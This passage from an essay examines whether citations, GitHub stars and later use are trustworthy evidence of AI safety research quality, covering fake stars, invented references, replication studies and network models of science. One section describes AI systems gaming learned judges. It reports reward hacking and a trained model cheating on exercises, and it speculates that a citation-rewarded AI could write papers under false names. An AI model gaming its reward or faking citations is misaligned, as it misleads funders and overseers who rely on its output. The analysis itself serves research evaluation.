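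Ibrahim and colleagues found a real profile of a scientist whom 45 papers had each cited exactly 45 times in the same year. They also compared five suspicious authors with similar ordinary ones in Scopus, which covers only journals it has selected. In their best year, the suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar, while the ordinary ones had 43% fewer. A stricter database therefore removes most of the suspicious citations, but for AI safety it would also remove much of the genuine discussion, which takes place in preprints, company reports and forum posts.

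Some paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made or fabricated papers, also supply citations. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 retracted papers, over 90% of which came from three paper mills that often cited one another's work. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports that paper mills also offered journal editors a "citation booster", a promise to cite the editor's journal in their other fabricated papers. In a field as small as AI safety, 50 citations from a chemistry journal would look strange to anyone who read the list, but a funder who looked only at the total would not notice them.

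People also sell signs of practical use. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show appreciation. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, looked for two patterns in the site's records from July 2019 to December 2024:

- accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else
- groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time of one another

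A study of GitHub found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that seemed to have run campaigns to get them. In a check against a known malware campaign, the study's detection method found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. The method can also flag innocent users, since someone may open an account, star one project and lose interest.

Most of these projects were probably traps that spread malware, and about 90% had disappeared from the site. Among those that remained, AI was the most common subject apart from spam and phishing. Many of the AI projects accompanied academic papers or belonged to start-ups. A safety group that reports its star count to a funder is therefore using a measure that people in neighbouring fields already inflate by buying stars.

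Buying stars doesn't seem to work for long. In a study by He and colleagues, a 1% rise in a project's fake stars was associated with an estimated 0.07% rise in real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned negative. This may be partly because people who buy stars tend to run worse projects. Few of the projects suspected of having fake stars showed evidence of use. Only 229 had published software packages, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

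Download counts have a similar weakness. A script can download the same package thousands of times, and ordinary automated testing can do this without anyone intending to inflate the count.

### Invented references

A citation of a paper that doesn't exist can't be evidence that anyone used it. Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who let a model fill in their reference lists may not notice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often this happens by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers.

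Some genuine references also fail to match any database, because of formatting errors, for example. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of failed matches before language models became common as a baseline, and counted only the later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in a large collection of biomedical journal papers and 1.91% in a collection of social science preprints. The team estimated that the four collections it studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. When biology preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, about 85% of those references remained after review and editing.

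Other researchers have looked for invented references at AI conferences, where much safety research appears. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conference series on language processing. Software flagged references it could not match, and the researchers searched for each one by hand. They found 20 papers with at least one invented reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from about 0.3% to 2.6% of papers. These are minimum figures, because the software checked only some kinds of reference.

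Estimates of fabricated citations at NeurIPS differ because researchers used different counting rules. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, or about 1%, had a fabricated citation. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found at least two likely cases in about one in twenty NeurIPS papers, but they also counted real titles with largely wrong authors. Smaller fields are also affected. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

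The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) withdrew its acceptance of more than 100 papers for its 2026 conference after human experts confirmed that some of their references did not exist. ICLR rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without saying so. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a blog post by Jessica (2026), describes a debate about whether conferences should retract papers with nonexistent references or let the authors correct them. Sakai and colleagues advise against immediate penalties, because an author may have copied the error from a search engine or reference manager.

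Invented references are still too rare to change most citation counts by much. They are more useful as evidence of how authors chose the rest of their references. Someone who cites a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it, and may not have read the real papers they cite either. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in these papers also tended to go to more productive and more cited researchers than the references in comparable papers did, a pattern that checking whether each reference exists would miss.

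### AI systems that write and cite papers

AI agents make citations cheaper to produce. Suppose an agent can write a passable paper for $20. A group that wanted 1,000 more citations could have it write 100 papers, each citing ten of the group's results, for $2,000. If the papers discussed the results sensibly and appeared on several websites, their citations would be much harder to spot than a fake-news article's citation in a chemistry journal.

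Citation counts can become misleading without anyone intending it. A laboratory might run a thousand agents on safety projects that all start from its own earlier research. The agents would cite that research for good reasons, but the number of citations would mostly reflect how much computing power the laboratory had used. Agents built on the same model would also tend to share its mistakes, so their citations would not be fully independent judgments of the research.

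The problem gets worse if companies or funders reward an AI system for the citations its work is likely to receive. Tong and colleagues have already trained a generator of research ideas this way. Training can try many thousands of ways of presenting an idea and keep those that score highest, while a person who wants citations can try only a few.

Suppose a judge's score is again value plus noise with a variance of 3, and that one idea in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 20 points to the score and nothing to the value. The top-scoring idea out of 1,000 would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in value, because usually none of the 1,000 would contain the phrase. Choosing from 100,000 ideas would give a worse result. About ten would contain the phrase and one of those would win, with an average value of only about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the phrase did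 not affect the score, the winner would average about 2.2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder version of this. If informative answers tend to be longer, a learned judge may reward length, and a system trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no better. A judge of research could similarly reward abstracts that promise broad results. According to the paper, its models were unlikely to manipulate the judge deliberately, but more capable ones might. The model that MacDiarmid's team trained learned to cheat on its exercises, and a system rewarded for actual citations could conceivably learn to produce them itself by writing papers under other names.

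If similar models propose the research, predict its citations and choose the references, their predictions could come true even if nobody finds out whether the research works. Zhao and colleagues point to a related feedback loop, in which future models train on papers containing today's invented references.

### Research that earns few quick citations

An honest researcher may respond to a target by choosing a different project. In the earlier example of papers A and B, a researcher whose contract ends in two years has good reason to write paper A, which attracts citations sooner, even though paper B does far better in the end. Targets are also likely to discourage replications, negative results and slow theoretical work. Even an excellent replication, for example, often leads people to cite the original paper.

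There is little direct evidence that this happens in AI safety. The lack of independent replications in Navaie's sample of alignment papers is consistent with it, as is the tiny share of agent foundations papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Academic researchers also have a motive, because hiring and tenure in academic AI often depend on accumulating peer-reviewed publications, as Fortune (2026) reports.

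All of these facts have other explanations. Replicating a result about a commercial model may require access that outsiders don't have, and referees may prefer new results whether or not anyone counts citations. Much theory appears on forums instead of at conferences. People who came to AI safety because they worry about advanced AI may also care less about citations than academics in other fields.

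Critical results can attract a lot of attention too. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders prompted replies from other researchers and wide debate about the method. But the team was already well known. A student who reported the same failure could not have counted on as many readers, and might have had trouble convincing them that the fault was in the method and not in the student's code.

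Quick uptake can be a good reason to choose a project. If a test will help laboratories catch misbehaviour in this year's models, a researcher may be right to choose it over a theory that would take ten years to develop. Targeting uptake distorts the choice only when the researcher would otherwise have chosen the slower project on its merits.

A funder could look for this distortion when it changes its own rules. Suppose it announces that from next year it will give more weight to citations. If the share of replications in its applicants' work then falls, but stays the same among similar researchers who rely on other funders, the rule is the likely cause. The test would be stronger if the funder introduced the rule in only half of its programmes, chosen at random.

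### Defences and their weak points

Using several measures reduces the effect of error in any one of them. In the example with a noise variance of 3, the top 1% on a single measure averaged 1.33 in value. If a funder averaged three such measures with independent noise, the top 1% would average about 1.88. But if the noise in each pair had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a famous name raises citations, stars and downloads together, the average would be only about 1.54. People can also learn to raise a combined score, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that multiple metrics lead to similar dynamics.

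Software can screen every paper for crude fraud. Russinovich and colleagues checked references for about four cents a paper in one scan. Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring each author by the largest number $n$ such that $n$ papers each cite the author at least $n$ times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% score 12 or less, while five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score highly, so a high score justifies a closer look but does not prove misconduct. Citation sellers could avoid detection by placing one citation in each of many papers.

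Auditors who check papers at random can examine what software misses. If a funder carefully audited 5% of papers, someone with 20 papers that contained traded citations would have about a 64% chance of having at least one audited. Audits can also estimate how much of a citation count reflects real use. Suppose a paper has 400 citations and an auditor reads a random 50 of the citing papers. If 10 of them depend on the result, the share among all 400 is probably between about 11% and 33%. The auditor still has to judge what counts as dependence, and authors can write a sentence that makes an unnecessary citation look essential.

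Another defence is to keep one measure out of the reward. A funder could consider citations when awarding grants and separately track how many outside teams run the grantees' code. If citations rose while outside use stayed flat, the funder would have reason to suspect that citations had become less informative. Similarly, a company that trained an AI system to predict citations could test the system's ideas with experts whose opinions were never used in training. This defence stops working if the funder starts cutting grants because of low outside use, since grantees will then have a reason to raise outside use too.

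Reformers of research assessment want evaluators to rely less on numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which grew out of a meeting of cell biologists in 2012, asks institutions and funders not to judge individual papers or scientists by the impact factors of journals. The Leiden Manifesto, which specialists in research metrics published in 2015, sets out ten principles, the first of which is that numbers should support expert judgment, not replace it. It also warns that indicators change the behaviour of the people they measure, and recommends that evaluators regularly review and update the indicators.

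Neither document fully solves the problem for AI safety. The San Francisco Declaration is mainly about journals, so a funder that ranked forum posts and preprints by their own citation counts could follow its central recommendation and still reward popularity. Reading the work takes time that small funders may not have. Referees often disagree, and they may be impressed by a famous name or prefer research like their own.

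A stricter count includes only uses that would have failed if the result had been false. Such uses are harder to fake than stars or references, because somebody has to build something that works. But a good paper may have only two or three of them, so the count depends a lot on chance, and people have to read the later work to find them. AI agents could also produce many working extensions that nobody needs. An argument about AI systems that don't yet exist may have no use of this kind for years, so a funder that relied on this count alone would give it no credit.

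## Whether later use follows truth in a field without settled methods

People who treat later use as evidence often assume that false results eventually lose their users. For this to happen, work built on a false result has to fail, someone has to trace the failure to that result and tell others, and the others have to stop using it. If all of this usually happens, a result that people still use after several years is more likely to be true than it seemed when they first took it up.

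### The argument step by step

Suppose an interpretability team reports that a direction in a language model's activations shows whether the model has recognised a test. Other teams change the activity along this direction to see how the model behaves without that recognition. Suppose a researcher also argues in an essay that people could control very capable AI systems through a chain of supervision, in which each system supervises a slightly more capable one. Other researchers work out how long the chain should be and what it would cost. Both the team's claim and the essay's claim are wrong, but nobody knows this yet.

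If the direction tracks something else, such as how formal the prompt is, a team that applies it to casual prompts will probably get strange results. The team may first suspect its own code, but it can investigate by trying more prompts. But a false claim can survive if tools based on it work for some other reason, as in Makelov and colleagues' example of an edit that changed a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

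Papers about the chain of supervision don't fail in this way. A cost estimate can be careful and consistent even if the chain would break at a level of ability no existing system has reached. If companies never build such systems, or control them by other means, nobody will see the chain break. If companies rely on it and it does break, the correction may come too late. Researchers can test short chains on current models, but success there supports the essay only if stronger systems behave similarly. A critic may also find a mistake just by reading the essay. Mathematicians catch many false proofs this way, but they agree on what makes a proof valid much more than people agree on what makes an argument about future AI convincing.

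Let $c$ be the chance that a false result loses its users through the whole process of failure, tracing, publication and response. If true results never lose users this way, and people drop true and false results equally often for other reasons, the likelihood ratio of continued use is

$$\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

The table uses hypothetical numbers for the two cases. Each percentage in the first four rows assumes that the steps above it have happened.

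| | Interpretability claim | Argument about future AI |
|---|---|---|
| A later project fails because the result is false | 80% | 5% |
| Its authors trace the failure to the result | 50% | 50% |
| They publish what they found | 40% | 80% |
| Others stop using the result | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of correction after one later project | 11% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of continued use after one project | 1.13 | 1.01 |
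| Chance of correction after ten independent projects | 58% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio of continued use after ten projects | 2.4 | 1.1 |

No single step in the interpretability column is very unlikely, but one later project still leads to a correction only about a ninth of the time. With ten independent projects, continued use becomes useful evidence and would raise someone's confidence in the interpretability claim from 50% to about 70%. For the argument about future AI, it would raise their confidence from 50% to only about 52%. Even that is probably too high, because the ten projects all lack the same evidence about systems that don't yet exist, so they aren't really independent.

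### Finding and reporting failures

Psychologists have studied their own errors more than AI safety researchers have. *Correction notices in psychology* describes how Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recalculate results in 35 articles from the journal *Cognition* whose authors had shared their data. In 24 articles, at least one value didn't match. Even with the original authors' help, the team couldn't reproduce some results in 13 articles. Yet psychology journals publish only about one correction for every 100 articles. Some of the mismatches may have been trivial, but the comparison suggests that most errors stay uncorrected unless somebody looks for them.

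Researchers who find a problem often keep it to themselves. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 13 psychology researchers each explained publicly why they had lost confidence in one of their own findings. A survey across disciplines suggested that many other scientists had similar doubts but rarely made them public.

Reporting a failure in someone else's work can be unpleasant too. In a 2019 study, the machine-learning researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce many papers and failed with nearly 100. He withheld their titles because, as he explains in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), he feared that readers would treat his failure as proof that nobody could reproduce the papers, and that this would distress junior authors. The study had already brought him many emails, some heated. When he later released citation data on the papers, he added a little noise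 so that readers couldn't easily identify them. This was considerate, but it also kept people who were building on those papers from learning that he had failed to reproduce them.

Navaie's pilot audit included ten alignment papers: four on human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent check of its central claim. The audit recorded only what each paper itself cited, so it would not count a later replication, and a paper reporting a new result can hardly cite a replication of it. Readers of these papers therefore saw no outside check, but the audit does not show whether anyone carried one out afterwards.

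The same audit found a substantive discussion of limitations in nine of the ten papers, but only one met its standard for complete reporting and only one its standard for transparency. If this pattern is typical, alignment researchers often warn that their results may not hold but seldom provide what an outsider would need to check. Navaie is now coding at least 30 papers with a second person, which should give a more reliable estimate.

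AI safety has one advantage over psychology in that a researcher can describe a failed experiment in a forum post within a day, without having to persuade journal editors that the failure is interesting.

### Citations after a failed replication

When a failure does become public, people may go on using the result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers containing an experiment that other teams had repeated. The papers came from three large replication projects, with 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

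The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. By comparison, an average paper in the leading psychology journals received three to six a year. The gap did not shrink significantly after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also examined roughly 2,000 later papers that cited the failed results, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

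The researchers suggest that referees and editors may accept weaker evidence for a more interesting result. Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes fairly well, so people in the field apparently had some sense of which results were weak. But the researchers couldn't test their explanation because they couldn't observe the papers that journals rejected.

#### How 153 citations became "153 times"

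By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations in total than those that succeeded. The original article awkwardly described replicable papers as "cited 153 times less". UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, turned the difference into a ratio and said that papers that can't be replicated are "cited 153 times more". It also gave a figure of "300 times more" for papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

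These ratios are impossible for typical papers. If a replicable paper has 300 citations, a paper with 153 more has 453, but a paper with 153 times as many has 45,900. Horizons magazine's *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* nevertheless repeated the figure of 300 times, while Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reported the difference correctly. Anyone who repeats the ratio and cites the original study is citing a real source for a result that isn't in it.

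#### A decline in a larger sample

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found more sign of correction. They compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after each paper's failure to replicate became public. Their model allowed for the usual rise and fall of citations as a paper ages. After the failure, predicted citations fell from about 24 to 21 a year, a 14% decline, and the effect grew over time.

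This design avoids comparing papers that may differ in how interesting they are. It still can't show that the replications caused the decline, because other criticism of the same research may have appeared around the same time. Approving citations probably fell by more than 14%, since some later authors cite a paper to mention that it failed. But even if the failed replications caused all of the decline, most authors who would have cited these papers still did.

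Researchers may also drop an idea for reasons that have little to do with its failures. *Psychology, replication & beyond* compares debates in psychology to trench warfare, in which supporters point to the successful replications and critics to the failed ones until people lose interest. In interpretability, the number of papers on sparse autoencoders kept rising even after Google DeepMind published negative results.

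### Whether replicable papers attract more citations

Raff reanalysed the data from the three replication projects and reached a different conclusion. He could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80 papers, and used 139 instead. The difference probably comes from the psychology project, which covered 100 studies. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included only the 41 on which experts had placed bets, which makes 80 with the 18 and 21 studies from the other two projects. They report similar results when they add most of the other psychology studies, though the gap within psychology alone was small and not statistically significant.

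Raff also objected to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. In his version of the data, the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639. This objection has less force against the 153-citation estimate, because they calculated its uncertainty in a way that doesn't require the two to be equal.

His stronger point is that fields and journals differ greatly in how often authors cite. If a field with many citations also happens to have many failed replications, pooling it with others can make citations seem related to replication even when they aren't related within any field. He therefore fitted a model that estimated the relationship separately for each field, following citations year by year for up to ten years, and found no clear relationship in psychology, economics or social science. When he added a set of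 replications from medicine, the medical papers that replicated had more citations than those that didn't.

In machine learning, Raff compared citations among papers he had tried to reproduce himself. The ones he reproduced tended to have more citations, as did those whose authors had released code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), a review, mentions one later study with related results, by Obadage, Rajtmajer and Wu, and adds that very few papers have examined what encourages rigour in the field.

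The machine-learning result is encouraging for AI safety, since much safety research uses the same methods. People who want to use or improve a machine-learning technique usually have to run it, and they may turn to another if it doesn't work. But clear writing could make a paper easier to reproduce and more pleasant to cite. Raff chose many of the papers because they interested him, and another person might have succeeded where he failed. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that the original interpretation was correct, since a second team might obtain the same change in a model's behaviour and make the same mistake about why it happened.

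*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 had succeeded. Its best estimate is that a paper with ten times as many citations has about 1.7 times the odds of replicating, but the plausible range runs from no effect to about three times the odds. The data were 13 times as likely under a statistical model with no relationship between citations and replication as under a model with one (a Bayes factor of 13). In a separate analysis of about 34,000 articles, the statistical evidence in papers cited more than 1,000 times was about as strong as in papers cited ten times.

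These studies overlap heavily. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, point out that most investigations of replicability reanalyse the same set of about 170 replications, so the results from psychology count for much less than several independent studies would. Together, the studies suggest that in psychology correct findings are about as likely to be highly cited as incorrect ones, though a modest relationship in either direction remains possible. In machine learning, correct findings may be more likely to be highly cited.

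### Review scores and later citations at NeurIPS

Experts often disagree about which papers are good, so their opinions may not be a better guide than citations. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that one committee accepted 43 of these papers and the other accepted only 22 of those 43. If the second committee had chosen at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate, it would have accepted about ten of them. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

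Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores, adjusted for how generous each reviewer was, with the logarithm of each paper's citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size. Among 680 rejected papers that they found had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

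Accepted papers showed no correlation partly because they were similar, since the committees had already rejected most papers with low scores. The scores were also noisy. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after the adjustment, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Both problems would partly hide any real relationship.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that either measure was right. Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. A weak correlation could mean that referees miss important work, or that citing authors care little about the rigour referees look for.

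The experts who bet on replications did better, perhaps because they had a narrower question, which was whether a particular experiment would work again, and someone was about to test it. A funder could ask similar questions about safety research, such as whether a reported effect will appear in three other language models, but it would still need to pay someone to run the experiments.

### A belief built up by citation

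Selective citation can make a disputed claim look settled. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

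He identified three ways in which the literature had given the claim more authority than the evidence justified:

- **Citation bias.** Authors overwhelmingly cited the experiments that supported the claim and neglected those that weakened or contradicted it.
- **Amplification.** Papers with no new data, such as reviews, repeated the claim and greatly increased the number of sources that seemed to support it.
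- **Invention.** Some authors cited a paper as having shown something that it had only proposed, so a hypothesis became a fact.

Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citation that led to support for the claim. A few hundred citations can produce so many because each citation can be part of many chains. Suppose four experiments support a claim, ten early reviews cite all four, and ten later reviews cite all ten early ones. Those 140 citations create 400 chains from the later reviews to the experiments. A reader who follows the references from any later review will find ten early reviews that agree, all based on the same four experiments.

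Similar patterns appear in other subjects. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* mapped the references in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. The studies often cited one another, but only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation worked. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traced often-repeated figures about irrigation, food and water through thousands of documents. Some citation chains ended in a document that gave no source for the figure or did not contain it.

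These cases don't show how common the problem is, because researchers tend to map a literature when they already suspect something is wrong with it. Greenberg's case is still troubling, because medical researchers could have cited existing experiments that weakened the claim. An argument about future AI may have no such experiments. If twenty papers cite an essay for the claim that advanced AI systems will "probably" behave in some way, and the next twenty drop "probably", readers can still catch the change by going back to the essay.

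### Kuhn's account and the dispute over AI alignment

Psychology, medicine and machine learning at least have fairly settled ideas about what a successful experiment looks like. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described fields that lack such agreement, such as research on electricity before Benjamin Franklin. Rival schools each start from their own foundations and disagree about which facts a theory has to explain. Such a field matures when somebody makes a discovery so convincing that others adopt it as a model for their own work, which Kuhn called a paradigm.

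Researchers with a paradigm spend most of their time on what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles the paradigm leaves open using methods their colleagues accept. Because they know fairly precisely what to expect, they notice when something goes wrong. At first they usually blame the researcher or the equipment. If enough serious anomalies resist explanation, the field may enter a crisis and eventually adopt a new paradigm.

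In a field with a paradigm, a false result about a small puzzle will probably conflict with something that other people know how to check. In a field without one, a member of one school can dismiss another school's failed experiment as irrelevant. The members of each school can also use one another's work heavily. If five schools hold incompatible theories, and each has a founding paper that all its members use, at most one of the five papers can be right, however often each is cited.

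Popular results can be false even in a field with a paradigm. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system for more than a thousand years, although it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. It predicted the positions of the planets reasonably well, and its long use was good evidence that it was useful. Kuhn doubted that successive paradigms bring scientists ever closer to a complete and true account of nature.

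Many people in AI alignment call the whole field preparadigmatic, but Sharkey rejects the label for interpretability. The disagreement is easier to settle for particular areas than for alignment as a whole.

Research on adversarial robustness looks fairly close to normal science. A researcher can take a known set of images, limit how much an attacker may change each one, and measure how often a model still classifies them correctly. Others can then try stronger attacks. In agent foundations, by contrast, researchers still disagree about which mathematical description of an agent to study. Navaie's audit provides slight evidence of such differences within experimental work. All four papers on red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none of the six papers on human feedback or interpretability did. This difference partly reflects the papers'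 topics, since the red-teaming and robustness papers were about such tests.

Someone can accept all this and still think that alignment as a whole lacks a paradigm. The main disagreement is about whether results on current models will hold for much more capable ones. If they do, areas with good tests are already solving parts of the problem, and the field can grow by adding more such areas. If advanced systems behave in fundamentally different ways, researchers could agree on how to measure robustness to altered images and still have no shared way to tell whether a powerful system is safe. Navaie stresses a related difficulty. Ordinary AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to provide evidence that a system will not do certain things, even under untested conditions.

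Within one paper, some citations can rest on much better evidence than others. People who use a robustness test can find out within weeks that a new attack defeats it. They may also cite an essay on the long-term risks of AI in their introduction, but their experience with robustness adds no weight to that citation.

People can also mistake agreement about procedure for agreement about truth. Navaie proposed standards for documenting safety research and tested the scoring system on eight alignment papers. The coding had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so people can apply the standards fairly consistently. A paper could meet all of them and still be wrong, although its errors should be easier to find.

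### Credit, diversity and the division of labour

Some philosophers have argued that a scientific community can find the truth even if its members mostly want recognition. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) considers how researchers should divide themselves between competing approaches. If they all follow the evidence in the same way, they may all choose the approach that currently looks best. The community would often do better if a few of them worked on a less promising approach, in case the leading one fails. Researchers who compete for credit have a reason to do this, because they will share the credit with fewer others if the neglected approach succeeds.

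Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two approaches to a safety problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being sound, approach B has a 30% chance, and they can't both be sound. If an approach is sound, each person working on it has an independent 30% chance of finding the solution. If anyone finds it, everyone working on that approach gets an equal share of a prize.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone succeeds | Expected share of the prize for each person on A | Expected share for each person on B |
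|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% | 5.8% | – |
| 8 | 2 | 72% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 76% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

The best division is six and four. If all ten people start on approach A, the first to switch to B can expect 9% of the prize instead of 5.8%, so someone will switch. A second person also gains by switching, but a third would not. Eight people end up on A and two on B, which gives most of the benefit of the best division although nobody aimed for it.

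In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that society usually gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding whoever is first encourages a good division of labour. The custom suits AI safety less well because confirmation is so scarce in the field. When two teams published inoculation prompting in the same month, each made the other's result more credible. A strict priority rule would have given the slower team almost no credit for this, and it gives researchers little reason to attempt replications.

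Both arguments assume that the community will eventually recognise which approach succeeded and reward those who worked on it. Citations may instead reward working on a popular approach. If people mostly cite others who use the same approach, each of the ten researchers on approach A has nine colleagues who might cite them, while the first person to move to approach B has none. Nobody then has a reason to move, and the chance of success stays at 58%. With a conceptual argument about future AI, the community may not learn who was right until long after it has handed out jobs and grants.

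Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates scientists who do learn from results. They choose between two methods, try the one they think is better, and see the outcomes of colleagues' trials. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster, but were more likely to choose the worse one, than communities in which scientists saw only some of their colleagues' results.

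A run of bad luck can end research on a good method too early. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. The new method has a 6.4% chance of failing all of its first three trials. If the whole field sees those failures and gives up, nobody will collect the evidence that would show the mistake. If three separate groups each run three trials before hearing from the others, the chance that all of them see only failures is less than 0.03%.

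*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) found that stubbornness can have a similar benefit, since people with strong initial opinions keep testing a method after others would have stopped. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may not agree for a very long time. To help, diversity has to last long enough for a fair test and then end as researchers accept the evidence. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, such as when the community is small, trials are few and the methods differ only slightly. In easier cases, sharing everything works better.

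AI safety is a small field with hard problems, so the case for protecting some diversity seems fairly strong. A funder could support a few groups that keep testing an unpopular method for a fixed time, and ask them to say in advance what would make them stop. This works for an interpretability method, because its users can observe whether it succeeds. In a debate over the chain of supervision, stubborn people on both sides would preserve diversity but have few results to learn from. Hiding results to preserve diversity wouldn't make sense, because too few people in AI safety publish their failures already.

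Uptake may also help decide which results to check. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* models a community that publishes results first and then replicates mainly those that attract interest, measured by citations. This takes much less work than replicating everything before publication, because most papers attract little interest. In the psychology data behind the model, nearly 40% of articles had five or fewer citations after three years. The approach doesn't depend on popular results being true more often than others, but somebody has to carry out the replications, and even popular results often go without them. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* searched for replications of 89 highly cited medical studies and found suitable ones for only 24.

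## Comparing AI-assisted with unassisted safety research by later use

Psychologists could compare citations with replications because other teams had repeated many of the experiments, but AI safety has no comparable set of replications. A funder who wants to know whether AI assistance makes safety research better, or only increases the amount of it, might instead compare how much people later use AI-assisted and unassisted work. This is hard to do well because AI-assisted papers also differ from unassisted ones in other ways, and most areas of AI safety produce too few papers to detect a modest difference.

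### Which papers count, and per what

In AI-assisted research, AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing ideas, running experiments, analyzing results or writing. The term covers both papers that a chatbot drafted about experiments people ran and research in which AI agents designed and ran the experiments. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, though they acknowledge that heavy use of AI for ideas or analysis blurs the line. A funder couldn't use a comparison that pooled the two to decide which kind to pay for.

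The simplest way to find out how much AI contributed to each of the four parts is to ask authors when they submit a paper. Some will understate it if they expect referees to disapprove. Most large studies instead look for signs of AI use in the text. Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then checked whether the words in newer abstracts looked more like the originals or the rewrites. This method misses text that authors edited heavily, and it can't show whether AI ran the experiments. Some fields also used the words typical of AI before chatbots existed, so *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) subtracts each field's average score for 2020.

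When some papers are wrongly classed as AI-assisted or unassisted, the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is. If AI-assisted papers truly received 25% more citations, but a fifth of the papers in each group belonged in the other, the measured difference would be about 14%.

The answer also depends on whether we count citations per paper, per year or per hour of work. Suppose a researcher without AI works 2,000 hours a year and writes two papers, each with 20 citations after two years. With AI, she works 1,600 hours and writes four papers, each with 14.

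| Unit | Citations without AI | Citations with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| One researcher for a year | 40 | 56 | +40% |
| 100 hours of her work | 2 | 3.5 | +75% |

Her typical paper now gets fewer citations, but her grant produces more citations than before. Someone who has to read the papers would care about the first row, while a funder might care more about the second. Hours become hard to interpret once agents do much of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports fees of about $4 an hour to run an AI agent, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so total cost may be a better unit than hours.

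### A matched design

A careful comparison could go as follows:

1. The evaluators list every safety paper, report and forum post from a given period and record how much AI contributed to each, before anyone looks at citations.
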